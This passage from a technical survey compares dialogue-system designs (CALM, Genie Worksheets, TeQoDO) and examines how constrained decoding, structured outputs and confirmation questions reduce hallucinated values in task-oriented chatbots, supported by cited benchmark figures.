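In their test, CALM with GPT-4 passed 68 of 71 scripted banking conversations (95.8%), and an older Rasa design passed 34 (47.9%). The older design was an intent classifier, which sorts each message into one of a fixed list of categories, so the result is not evidence against freely prompted models, although people sometimes cite such results that way. The developers also had the 71 conversations available while they built both systems. The result shows that CALM handles corrections and changes of subject better than a classifier does, but it provides little evidence of how often either system states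 something false.

### Models that fill in declared fields

Genie Worksheets, from Stanford, does have a comparison with a freely prompted model. In this system, which Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) present in *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*, the developer fills in something like a spreadsheet. Each row is a field with a type and a description, and further columns settle most of the questions that the restaurant schema raised:

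| Column | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Kind | Whether the value comes from the user, from the result of an operation, or from the system's internal code |
| Enum values | The closed list, if there is one |
| Required | Whether the task can go ahead without a value |
| Don't ask | Whether to record the value if the user offers it but never ask for it, such as a seating preference |
| Confirmation | Whether the user must confirm the value |
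| Predicate | When the field applies, such as a visa number only for international students |
| Action | What code to run once the field has a value |

A field's type can also be a record. If the booking worksheet declares that its restaurant field holds an entry from the restaurant database, the field accepts Taberna but not the invented Casa Lola. The "kind" column serves the same purpose as the reference line in the schema above, since the model should not supply a booking number that comes from an operation.

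The model translates each message into changes to these fields. A fixed algorithm then decides what happens:

1. If the user asked a question, run the query and report the result, or ask for whatever the query still needs.
2. Ask the user to confirm any new value that needs confirmation. For the others, run the field's action.
3. If a task has all its values, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, ask for the first required value that is missing.

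If the user writes "Book Taberna for four", the algorithm finds that the time is missing and issues an instruction to ask for it. The model's second job is to put that instruction into words. This last step is less secure than the others because it relies on a prompt to keep the model to the instruction.

Joshi and colleagues recruited 62 people and randomly assigned each to Genie or GPT-4 Turbo with function calling. Both systems used the same model and could search the same data.

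| Task | Goal completed, GPT-4 Turbo alone | Goal completed, Genie | Conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo alone hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking | 54.5% | 91.6% | 5 of 10 |
| Support ticket | 0% | 80.0% | 4 of 11 |
| Course enrolment | 10.0% | 80.0% | 7 of 10 |

GPT-4 Turbo also submitted forms too early and skipped confirmations. The error analysis for Genie counts misread requests instead of hallucinations, so the study doesn't show how much hallucination decreased. The model misread between 6% and 14% of what users said, depending on the task. In restaurant booking, about two thirds of those errors were wrong operations, and the rest were wrong or missing queries. To help users notice misreadings, Genie repeats its interpretation of the question and asks for confirmation before any action that changes something.

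GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a current one would do better alone, but a second experiment suggests that the structure would still be worth having. On a benchmark of banking, travel and trivia conversations, the much smaller GPT-4o-mini with Genie chose the right action more often than GPT-4 Turbo without it in all three domains (82.5 against 55.1 in banking).

A toolkit designed to restrict a model's behaviour can still fail to do so. Joshi and colleagues also wrote two restaurant-booking programs in NeMo Guardrails, one such toolkit, and ran four test queries ten times each. Both programs handled the first query every time and failed the third every time.

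### Rigid and costly

The usual objection to fixed flows is that they are rigid and take a lot of work to write. This is true of dialogue trees, the older method in which a developer writes out every turn a conversation might take. The number of paths grows exponentially, and users soon leave the ones the developer planned.

Flows and worksheets avoid most of that because they describe the task and leave out the conversation. The transfer flow has no steps for a user who changes the amount halfway through, because CALM handles corrections, interruptions and cancellations with ready-made patterns that work for every flow. Its banking assistant took 1,169 lines of code and data, compared with 1,713 for the intent classifier. Joshi and colleagues needed nine lines for a banking policy that took 31 in an earlier system. Lines are a crude measure of effort, and in both cases the developers of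 the new system counted them.

*ADL* (2025), a paper on a competing language for building chatbots, points out, however, that CALM still needs explicit definitions of flows, replies and conversation states. Genie's support-ticket assistant needed eight worksheets with 29 fields and 18 conditions, and the model misread users more often there than in restaurant booking, which had four. Genie also costs about 25% more to run than GPT-4 Turbo alone, because it calls the model twice per turn.

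A large assistant may have more flows than fit in a prompt, so CALM can select the 20 most similar to the user's message. Bocklisch and colleagues report that the right flow was always among those selected, but the assistant they describe has only 14 flows, and a selection of 20 would include all of them.

Models can now do much of the writing. Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 turn each policy into a graph in six stages, with automatic checks that every step was reachable and that every change to an account had an authorisation step. They still compared the graphs with the policies by hand, but they made no edits, and reading a graph is much less work than writing one.

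Rigidity is harder to remove. In Genie's support-ticket assistant, 21% of the failures came from users who refused to give a required detail, which left the system with no way to continue. The Markov chain is similarly rigid because its probabilities come from past conversations, so even a sensible order gets a probability of zero if no human agent used it. The remedy in both cases is an explicit way out, such as CALM's command for handing over to a person.

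Some rigidity is probably worthwhile for a booking or a refund, because the system should not improvise there. Rigidity is harder to justify for questions with no side effects, such as whether Taberna has a terrace.

### Rewording the schema

A schema contains names and descriptions as well as rules, and the model has to interpret them. Older systems avoided this problem by training on one fixed ontology, but they needed new labelled conversations for every new service, which Schlapbach calls the "ontology bottleneck". When a model reads the schema at run time, the schema's wording becomes part of the input, and two developers will rarely describe the same slot in the same words.

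Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *SGD-X*, measured how much that matters. They suspected that SGD was too easy, because 71% of the operation names and 65% of the slot names in its supposedly unseen test services also occur in the training schemas. They had more than 400 crowd workers rewrite the names and descriptions in all 45 schemas, then arranged the results into five variants, each further from the original wording than the last. The conversations and correct answers stayed the same.

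Two state trackers trained only on the original wording did noticeably worse. The scores are joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every slot in the dialogue state is correct.

| Tracker | Original wording | Average of five rewordings | Relative drop | Drop on the worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGP-DST | 60.5% | 49.9% | 17.6% | 28% |
| T5DST | 72.6% | 64.0% | 11.9% | 19% |

SGP-DST's score dropped most on services seen in training, from 80.1% to 60.7%, apparently because the model had learned the exact phrases instead of their meaning.

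Average accuracy doesn't show whether a tracker gets the same turns right under every wording, so Lee and colleagues also computed schema sensitivity. For each turn, they divided the standard deviation of the five accuracy scores, one per variant, by the mean of those scores, then averaged the results over all turns. A turn that is right under four wordings and wrong under one has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so its sensitivity is 0.56. SGP-DST averaged 0.52 and T5DST 0.40, so rewording changed many individual answers.

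Training on more varied wording helps. T5DST recovered to 70.8% when Lee and colleagues also trained it on versions of the training schemas that had been translated into Mandarin, Korean and Japanese and back. With human paraphrases, it reached 73.3%. The descriptions seem to matter more than the names. *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling* (2022) found that a model given full descriptions was more accurate and more stable across the variants than one given only names.

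These trackers were small models from 2020 and 2021, and a current model would probably handle synonyms much better. Zhang and colleagues saw only minor differences when they changed the instructions and example values in their prompts, although they didn't reword the slot names. A designer can easily check whether wording matters by rewriting the schema a few times and running the same test conversations with each version.

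### Building the ontology from past conversations

Many companies have thousands of recorded conversations and no written ontology. Vukovic, Arps and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Ontology Relation Extraction via Constrained Chain-of-Thought Decoding*, tried to recover one from such recordings. Their method assumes that the important terms in each conversation are already known, for example "hotel", "price range" and "cheap". The model has to work out how they fit together, using four kinds of relation:

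- a domain has a slot (hotel, price range)
- a slot has a value (price range, cheap)
- a value belongs to a domain (cheap, hotel)
- two terms mean the same thing (cheap, low budget)

The program takes the five most likely first tokens and has the model, Gemma 2B, complete an answer from each. Some answers begin with a short recap of the task, a rudimentary chain of thought, and those tend to be better. Whenever the model opens a bracket to state a relation, constrained decoding limits it to the known terms and permitted relations until the bracket closes.

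The program then picks the answer in which the model was most confident. For each token inside a relation, it computes

confidence = P(most likely token) − P(second most likely token)

The confidence is the difference between the probabilities of the two leading candidates, so probabilities of 0.90 and 0.06 give 0.84, and 0.45 and 0.40 give 0.05. The program averages these figures over each relation and then over the whole answer. It keeps the answer with the highest average, then merges the relations from all conversations into one ontology.

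Vukovic and colleagues trained the model on MultiWOZ and tested it on SGD, as a company might train a model on public data and apply it to its own recordings. They scored the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed relations that are correct) with recall (the share of correct relations that the model found).

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MultiWOZ | 10.9 | 6.8 | 28.8 |
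| with constraints only | 12.0 | 7.4 | 32.3 |
| with five answers only | 10.6 | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| with both | 13.7 | 9.8 | 23.0 |
| Trained on SGD itself | 37.3 | 27.9 | 57.2 |

Despite the improvement, nine out of ten proposed relations were still wrong. Even with training data from SGD, nearly three quarters were wrong. Someone would have to check such an ontology by hand before it could be used.

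Without constraints, the model gave hotels a "reference number" slot, which it had memorized from MultiWOZ and which SGD doesn't have. Constraining the model to a list of terms removed that error, but the model still related listed terms incorrectly. It made "tuesday next week" a slot of hotels and assigned a Best Western hotel to the restaurant domain. The model's confidence didn't help much in filtering out these errors, because it was high for nearly everything.

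### TeQoDO

Vukovic, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-SQL Task-oriented Dialogue Ontology Construction*, dropped both the training and the list of known terms. In their system, TeQoDO, GPT-4o-mini builds an SQL database from nothing, one conversation at a time. Tables stand for domains, columns for slots, and the entries for values. For each conversation, the model goes through three steps:

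1. It queries the database to see which tables, columns and values already exist.
2. It summarises the conversation as a dialogue state, using the existing names where it can. This separates what is new from what the database already holds.
3. It writes SQL commands that add the new tables, columns or values. The prompt asks for changes that would help the user reach their goal.

It matters a lot that the model looks at the database before writing to it. When the model wrote its updates directly, it kept inventing new table names from one conversation to the next and ended with 168 tables for the six domains in the MultiWOZ test set, while the full method produced nine. The share of SQL commands that failed fell from 28.7% to 4.7%, and nearly all of that improvement came from the line in the prompt about the user's goal.

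TeQoDO scored an average F1 of 65.3 on MultiWOZ and 61.6 on SGD, compared with 40.0 and 38.1 for the 2024 method, which was trained on the same dataset in each case. These averages aren't quite comparable, because TeQoDO's also cover user intents and system actions, which the older method doesn't predict. Over domains, slots and values alone, TeQoDO averages 62.6 and 54.8, which is still clearly higher, but the trained method was better on values in both datasets.

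The scoring was also generous, since a predicted name counted if a language model judged it similar enough to the real one. For example, "hotel_bookings" could match "hotel". That difference wouldn't bother a person reading the ontology, but a program that looks up a column by name would fail. When only exact matches counted, TeQoDO's F1 was 12.3 on MultiWOZ and 8.3 on SGD.

In a more practical test, Vukovic and colleagues checked whether a state tracker could use the result. They trained TripPy-R, an existing tracker, with one MultiWOZ domain left out, then tested it on that domain with either the true slots or TeQoDO's.

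| Domain | Joint goal accuracy, true ontology | Joint goal accuracy, TeQoDO's ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 41.3% | 26.7% |
| Restaurant | 25.2% | 23.9% |
| Attraction | 24.9% | 44.8% |
| Train | 30.9% | 29.1% |
| Taxi | 28.3% | 33.2% |
| Average | 30.1% | 31.5% |

On average, the automatic ontology did slightly better than the true one, but only because of the attraction domain. Without that domain, the true ontology averages 31.4% and TeQoDO's averages 28.2%. The gains in attractions and taxis may come from clearer names, such as "pickup_location" where MultiWOZ has "departure". If so, this is the SGD-X effect in reverse. All the scores are low because the tracker had no training in the domain.

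### When the specification is wrong

The hotel result shows that an incomplete ontology lowers accuracy. TeQoDO's version had no usable slots for the number of guests or the length of the stay, and accuracy fell by more than a third. Without a slot for the number of guests, the tracker can't record that a user wants a room for three people, and the query will run without an error and return rooms for two.

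Ontologies also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues added signature dishes and delivery details to a restaurant service and updated every database record, but at first left the policy skeleton unchanged. The system still found suitable restaurants in about nine conversations out of ten, but its Success score was only 34% with ChatGPT and 30% with GPT-3.5 because the skeleton had nothing about dishes or delivery. A written specification is at least quick to repair. Adding four template turns raised the scores to 78% and 86%, whereas an older system trained on 50 conversations from before the change scored zero.

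Enforcement makes such gaps more harmful. A prompted model that sees a list without "Turkish" may still write food = Turkish, and the query may find a new Turkish restaurant. If a program blocks every value not on the list, the query will never run with that value, and the user will hear that no such restaurant exists. Stricter enforcement therefore requires someone to keep the list more closely matched to the records.

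An ontology written by a model can also contain hallucinations, and a program will enforce those too. If "tuesday next week" is listed as a hotel slot, a check against the ontology will accept it. Duplicate names are a less obvious problem. While building its database, one version of TeQoDO searched for a guesthouse called "Allenbell" and found nothing, because an earlier conversation had stored it as "The Allenbell". In a live system, the user would get a false "nothing found". Vukovic and colleagues fixed this by making the search also return names with similar meanings.

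Past conversations can suggest slots and synonyms that a designer might not think of, but they are a poor source for the permitted values because they include mistakes and restaurants that have since closed. If the company has a database, a program can read the current names, foods and prices from it and update these values whenever a record changes.

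## Constraining the dialogue state and the database query

Once the list of permitted values matches the records, a program can enforce it by letting the model finish, rejecting an output such as price = bargain, and asking for another attempt. Alternatively, it can use constrained decoding, which restricts the choice of each token so that the model never produces "bargain".

### Blocking tokens

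A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most likely. Constrained decoding adds a step just before the pick, known as masking. The program keeps only the tokens that continue the beginning of some permitted output, sets all other probabilities to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

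- masked P(token) = P(token) / Z, if the token is allowed
- masked P(token) = 0, if it isn't

Z is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens. Suppose the model gives "cheap" 0.5, "bargain" 0.3 and "moderate" 0.2. Only "bargain" is not allowed, so Z is 0.7, and masking raises "cheap" to 0.71 and "moderate" to 0.29.

A program that constrains decoding needs the model's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that services such as OpenAI's didn't provide them at the time. OpenAI and Google have since built constrained decoding into their services, so a developer only has to supply the constraint.

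### Prefix trees and grammars

For a closed list of values, the program can store the permitted outputs in a prefix tree. If the model splits the three restaurant names into two tokens each, the tree looks like this:

```
start
├── Ta ── berna ── end
├── Es ── pana ─── end
└── Be ── irut ─── end
```

The allowed tokens are the branches that leave the current position. At the start there are three, and after "Ta" there is only "berna".

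A tree can't hold every possible database query, because queries can combine any number of conditions. A grammar describes them with a few rules instead:

```
query      = SELECT name FROM restaurants WHERE condition
condition  = test, or: test AND condition
test       = food = foodvalue, or: price = pricevalue
foodvalue  = 'spanish' or 'lebanese'
pricevalue = 'cheap' or 'moderate' or 'expensive'
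```

The second rule refers to itself, so a query can be any length. A parser reads the unfinished query and determines what may come next. After "WHERE price =" it allows three values, and it never allows a column that the table lacks. The same method works for JSON and for function calls, which models usually write in JSON.

A model's tokens rarely line up with the units of a grammar. One token may contain half a column name, and another may contain the end of a value and the quotation mark after it. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that masks that handle this mismatch badly can reduce accuracy significantly, apparently because they lead the model to split words in ways it rarely would by itself.

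### How an invented name becomes a real one

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the permitted outputs. Suppose the model is filling in a restaurant's name and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Ta" and 0.4 to "Es". After "Ta", it assigns 0.9 to "verna" and 0.1 to "berna". After "Es", "pana" is certain. If the database contains Taberna and Espana but not Taverna, masking blocks "verna" and makes "berna" certain after "Ta". This raises the probability of Taberna from 0.06 to 0.6, while Espana stays at 0.4.

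| Name | Model alone | With masking | Model's own odds among real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taverna | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Taberna | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| Espana | 40% | 40% | 87% |

Masking changes nothing at the first step, since "Ta" and "Es" both begin a real name. If the program picks "Ta", it then has to block "verna", which raises the probability of "berna" from 10% to 100%. The last column shows the probabilities if the model wrote freely and the program discarded every Taverna. Taberna would then make up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or 13%, of the remaining outputs.

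Masking divides the probability of each output by the Z values along its path. This gives 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6 for Taberna and 0.40 / 1 = 0.4 for Espana, a ratio of 3 to 2. With masking, a program that always takes the most likely token writes Taberna every time. Discarding illegal outputs instead divides both probabilities by 0.46, which keeps the model's ratio of 3 to 20. *AdapTrack* (2025) sets preserving the model's ratio between any two legal outputs as the goal of constrained decoding.

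In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and its answer was correct about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 or any five-digit binary string beginning with 1. Mixtral began with 0 about half the time, the grammar forced it to continue to 00000, and only 30% of its strings ended in 1.

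How much harm this does in a dialogue depends on what the user meant. The same probabilities could arise from three different requests:

| What the user wants | Model alone | With masking | Model's own odds among real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espana | 40% right, 54% invalid, 6% wrong | 40% right, 60% wrong | 87% right, 13% wrong |
| Taberna, misspelled as "Taverna" | 6% right, 54% invalid, 40% wrong | 60% right, 40% wrong | 13% right, 87% wrong |
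| A place called Taverna that isn't in the database | 54% right, 46% wrong | 100% wrong | 100% wrong |

Masking works best on the misspelling and badly on the other two. It also removes the invalid outputs, which are the easiest to deal with. If the model outputs "Taverna", a program can look it up, find nothing, and ask whether the user meant Taberna. If masking makes the model output "Taberna" instead, the lookup succeeds and the program doesn't ask the user to confirm.

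### Corrections and their cost

Park and colleagues proposed a correction called grammar-aligned decoding. It multiplies the probability of each token by c, the chance that the model would finish with a legal output if it continued unconstrained after that token. In the example, c is 0.1 after "Ta" and 1 after "Es". The products are 0.06 and 0.40, which rescale to the correct 13% and 87%.

Finding c is difficult because, for a grammar, it means adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from its earlier outputs. It starts with ordinary masking and, after each output, records how much probability it had to block. Once it has written Taberna, it has recorded that "Ta" leads to a legal name only 10% of the time, so it lowers the odds of "Ta" on the next attempt. The estimates become exact with enough attempts, but *Constrained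 Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands before it starts to converge.

SHIM, a newer method, does most of its computation in advance. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs and trains a very small second model to predict, from the parser's position, which tokens tend to lead to a legal output. Training takes at most five minutes per grammar. The paper compares the methods on 14 small grammars for logical formulas and on four SQL queries.

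| Method | Average time per output, formulas | Average time per output, SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 3.0 s | 3.9 s |
| ASAp | 16.6 s | 80.4 s |
| SHIM (simpler version) | 2.5 s | 4.8 s |

Özgü and colleagues had to simplify one of the SQL grammars because ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output with the full version. They limited ASAp to 100 attempts per grammar, and on 11 of the 14 grammars it ended further from the model's own probabilities than plain masking did. SHIM came closer than masking on 12 of the 14 and on most of the SQL queries, though masking was better on the only query that joined two tables. These tests measured closeness to the model's own probabilities, which is useful only when those probabilities favor good outputs.

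*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask applied, using a reward for each complete output. That avoids repeated attempts at run time but requires access to the model's weights.

A restaurant system can avoid most of this. When the permitted outputs are a list of names, the program can have the model score each full name and compare the totals to get their exact odds. MultiWOZ has 110 restaurants, so this takes 110 short calculations that share the same conversation. The computationally intensive corrections matter mainly when the model writes free-form SQL. If the model only fills slots and ordinary code builds the query, a prefix tree or scoring every option in the list is enough.

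### Masks in dialogue systems

Sato and Minami (2024) tested masking on state tracking in a Japanese paper whose title translates as *Schema-Based Suppression of Language Model Hallucination in Dialogue State Tracking*. They trained two sizes of T5, an older and fairly small language model, to write the dialogue state for SGD conversations as text. The mask changes with the position in that text. Where a slot name belongs, it allows only words from the schema's slot names. After the name, it allows only words from that slot's permitted values if the slot has a closed list, and anything if the slot is open. Operation names are restricted in the same way.

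| Model | Whole state correct | Slots correct | Operation correct | Output well formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, no mask | 35.6% | 56.7% | 79.4% | 99.8% |
| T5-base, mask | 40.3% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 96.5% |
| T5-large, no mask | 37.7% | 60.4% | 89.8% | 99.1% |
| T5-large, mask | 41.4% | 63.1% | 85.6% | 92.3% |

The mask made the state correct in about four more turns per hundred, but more outputs were malformed, and the larger model chose the operation less accurately. One possible reason is that the mask, as Sato and Minami describe it, restricts the model to a pool of permitted words, which would let it combine parts of two slot names. A prefix tree would also fix the order of the words.

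An older method from *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling* beat both models without a mask. It numbers the slots and operations in the prompt so that the model writes numbers instead of names. It got the whole state right in 55.4% of turns with T5-base and 59.3% with T5-large. Sato and Minami think the difference comes from the number of tokens the model has to predict. If so, a designer should make the output as short as possible before masking it.

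*GenTUS* (Lin, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) uses a mask that changes during the conversation. The model simulates a user to train dialogue systems, and writes each action as an intent, a domain, a slot and a value, such as "inform, hotel, area, north". An earlier simulator with no constraint often produced actions that were impossible under the ontology. The mask makes GenTUS follow a path through a graph in which the intents come from the ontology and the rest comes from the simulated user's goal. The graph grows as the conversation goes on, so if the system asks about cheap hotels, the user can then answer about price. Because the graph is separate from the model, Lin and colleagues could replace the ontology without retraining the model.

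A booking system could use the same idea. If a search returns only Taberna, the program could limit the name in the booking call to Taberna. But the user may still ask for a restaurant from earlier in the conversation, so the graph has to keep those names too.

### Structured outputs and function calls

Most developers now use an existing engine to compute the mask. They describe each operation in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields, types and permitted values of a JSON object, and the engine derives a grammar from that description. The dialogue state can then be the arguments of a function call, such as find_restaurants(food = "spanish", price = "cheap"). *Know Your Mistakes* (Dey, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that state tracking is equivalent to writing such a call.

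The engines differ widely in speed and in how many schemas they support. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them on schemas from a collection of almost 10,000, and the best supported twice as many as the worst. On function-call schemas, an 8-billion-parameter model took 15.4 milliseconds per token without a constraint, 30.3 with the engine Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance, which skips the model when only one continuation is legal. The benchmark is hosted in the Guidance project's repository. Outlines sometimes took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes on schemas with certain features, including closed lists of values.

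These figures are from early 2025, and engines have improved since. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a slowdown of 1.05 to 1.27 times on a recent version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, so speed is now rarely a reason to avoid masking. The finished output is still worth checking with an ordinary validator, which takes almost no compute, because an engine may accept a schema and then fail to enforce part of it.

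A function call can satisfy the schema and still be wrong. Verma compared constrained and unconstrained function calls on a standard benchmark, and separately counted how often each model made no call when no function was suitable.

| Model | Valid calls, free / constrained | Correct calls, free / constrained | Refrained when no function fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% / 100% | 52.0% / 57.5% | 91.5% |
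| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 100% | 55.5% / 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% / 100% | 54.5% / 54.5% | 46.0% |

With the constraint on, every call was valid, but more than 40% were still wrong. The constraint didn't help Llama and Mistral because their calls were already valid. Mistral also called a function in more than half of the cases where it should have called none. In a restaurant system, this could mean starting a new search when the user says thank you.

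Recent commercial models show the same gap between valid and correct output, and larger models aren't reliably better. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema to fill in. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its answers were correct in every field. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American". A database query that looks for an exact match is just as strict. (Singh and colleagues work for a company whose own model is in the ranking, in sixth place.)

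### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Much of the debate about structured output concerns another possible drawback, that having to write JSON might make a model reason less accurately. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started the debate by finding that strict formats could reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks but improve it on classification, where the answer comes from a fixed set. Four studies from 2026 have tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask.

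| Study | Models | Effect of asking for the format | Effect of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open-weight models | −3.9 points on average | −1.6 points on average |
| Fan | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini | −0.6, −36.2 and −28.0 points on hard maths | Not measured separately |
| Verma | Three open-weight models | From −3.4 to +5.7 points | −1.2, −4.4 and −25.3 points |
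| Nguyen and colleagues | Eleven open-weight models | A loss when the model reasons inside JSON | None, or a gain |

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36 showed it before the mask was applied. Three of the four commercial models tested performed no worse when asked for a format.

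Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the accuracy lost by requiring JSON depends on how close the model is to its limit. On easy school mathematics, JSON changed the four models' accuracy by no more than four points. On competition problems, it lowered Haiku's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% when Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the loss.

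Lee and colleagues tested the same version of Haiku on another set of competition problems and found no loss. The schemas probably explain much of the difference. Fan's schema required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe its approach and verify each step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before it reached the answer. But GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted with four times the token limit, so truncation can't be the only cause.

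Verma's result for Llama-3.1-8B, a drop of 25.3 points from the mask alone, is harder to reconcile with *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which proves that, under certain conditions, masking can't lower accuracy. In the proof, masking divides the probability of the correct answer by a product of Z values, none of which exceeds 1, so the probability stays the same or rises.

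The proof takes the reasoning before the answer as given. When unconstrained, Verma's Llama may have written out its reasoning before the JSON object, which a grammar that permits only the object would have prevented. This can't be confirmed from Verma's figures, but it would explain how both results can be right.

Under either explanation, the remedy is to let the model reason freely first and apply the mask only to the answer. In Fan's experiments, this recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. With a forced function call, which left no room to reason, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) starts the mask at the marker that closes the model's reasoning, and a model that never writes this marker gives no answer. A model that skips the reasoning and answers at once would escape the mask, so the first step has to allow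 only the start of the reasoning or a legal answer.

State tracking needs much less reasoning than competition mathematics. Mapping "somewhere that won't cost much" to price = cheap is closer to classification, where fixed options tend to help. Nguyen and colleagues also found their largest gains, up to 17.4%, with masks that excluded impossible answers as well as bad formatting, and a closed list of values is such a mask. Constraining the output therefore probably does little harm in a dialogue system, but results differed so much across Verma's three models that a team should test its own model with and without constraints before deciding.

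### "None of these"

Nguyen and colleagues' proof also requires the correct answer to be legal. This condition fails whenever a user asks for something that isn't on a closed list.

In the earlier example, the user wants Turkish food but the list has only Lebanese and Spanish. If the model gives "turkish" 0.95, "lebanese" 0.03 and "spanish" 0.02, masking removes "turkish" and rescales the other two to 60% and 40%. The state will most likely be food = lebanese, and the system will offer Beirut. The model's top prediction was correct, but the mask replaced it with a wrong value from the list.

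The "not_in_list" entry from the restaurant schema gives the model a correct answer that the grammar allows. But adding the entry to the grammar isn't enough. If the prompt doesn't mention it, the model might give it a probability of 0.1%, which would rise to only 2% after masking. The prompt has to explain the entry, and preferably show an example. Lee and colleagues found that combining a mask with a prompt that didn't describe the format produced incoherent text, so they left that combination out of their experiments.

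The order in which the model writes its output also matters. In the Taverna example, the model has already written "Ta" by the time the mask blocks it, so it can no longer choose "not_in_list". One solution is to put an open field before the closed one. The model first copies the user's own word, "Taverna", into the open field and then picks from the list. The name is then in its context when it picks, and the program can compare the two fields. The program can also tell the user "I have no restaurant called Taverna" instead of "nothing found".

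Function calling needs a similar option, either a "no search needed" operation or the ability to reply without a call, because Mistral's 46% suggests that some models will call whatever functions they have.

An escape option such as "not_in_list" causes errors if the model uses it too readily. A user who asks for "tapas" may well be happy with Spanish food, but if the model chooses "not_in_list", the system will wrongly report that it found nothing. A test set therefore needs requests that refer to listed values by unusual names, as well as requests for values that are not on the list.

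### Confidence and confirmation questions

Masking can't prevent an error like food = lebanese when the user asked for Spanish, because both values are valid. The system needs some sign that the state may be wrong, and a way to check it with the user.

The model's own probabilities are an obvious check, but the program has to read them before masking. After "Ta", the rescaled probability of "berna" is 100%, although the model gave it only 10%. A low Z is therefore a warning that the mask has forced a value the model didn't favor. The warning is imperfect, because Z also falls when the mask merely blocks an unusual space or quotation mark, and it stays high when the model is confidently wrong about a legal value.

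Probabilities of this kind also say nothing about a slot that the model left out. Dey and colleagues address this with what they call accountability modelling. They add a small classifier to a language model, which reads the conversation and estimates, for each of the 30 slots in MultiWOZ, the probability that the slot belongs in the state. They train both parts together. The program then compares these estimates with the state that the model wrote:

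1. If the state includes a slot with a probability below 0.1, remove it.
2. If the state lacks a slot with a probability of at least 0.5, have the model write a value for it.

In one example, the user asks for a park in the centre of town and the model writes only type = park. The classifier gives the area slot a score of 0.81, so the model adds area = centre.

| Llama 3.1 8B on MultiWOZ | Whole state correct | Turns with an extra slot | Turns with a missing slot |
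|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.3% | 12.2% | 23.7% |
| With the classifier | 67.1% | 13.2% | 18.3% |
| With the classifier and corrections | 70.5% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

Almost half of the improvement came from training with the classifier, before it corrected anything. The corrections mostly restored missing slots, but they also introduced some errors. For example, the program added a departure station, Cambridge, that the labels don't include. Two other models improved by about four points each.

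Dey and colleagues then replaced the automatic corrections with questions to the user. GPT-4o mini played the user, read the conversation, and agreed or disagreed with each doubtful slot. The state was correct in 70.8% of turns, practically the same as with automatic correction. They consider this a lower limit, arguing that real users know better what they want. That may be too optimistic. The questions are there because people accept an AI system's suggestions too easily, and such people may also confirm a wrong value when asked.

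Questions also take up the user's time. With the threshold at 0.5, the check for missing slots alone triggered in 7.5% of turns. A designer could accept automatic corrections for searches, which the user can easily repeat, and ask questions only for bookings and payments.

A more basic limitation is that the classifier judges only whether a slot belongs in the state, not whether its value is right. If the user asks for something cheap and the model writes price = moderate, the classifier does not flag the error, because the price slot does belong there. Dey and colleagues consider such errors a minor concern. Their figures imply that at least 2% of turns failed only because of a wrong value, since 29.5% of states were wrong and extra or missing slots can explain at most 27.3%.

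The question has to contain the value so that the user can catch these errors. This user would answer yes to "Shall I include a price range?" but could correct "Spanish food at a moderate price, is that right?" Genie also lets users catch errors by repeating its interpretation before it acts. The program should fill in the value from the stored state, because a model writing the question freely could write "cheap" when the query contains "moderate".

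## Looking up records and passing the result to the model

Suppose the user asks for a Spanish restaurant, and the dialogue state and the query are both correct. The query matches two records, Taberna and Espana. The model can still mislead the user, because it has only the information the lookup passes to it.

| What the lookup returns | What the model can't tell | False fact this invites |
|---|---|---|
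| Taberna's record only | Whether anything else matches | "Taberna is the only Spanish restaurant." |
| Taberna's record and a total of 2 | What the other restaurant is | Invented details of the other restaurant |
| Both records | Nothing relevant | Espana's price given as Taberna's |
| An empty list after a timeout | Whether the search ran at all | "There is no Spanish restaurant." |

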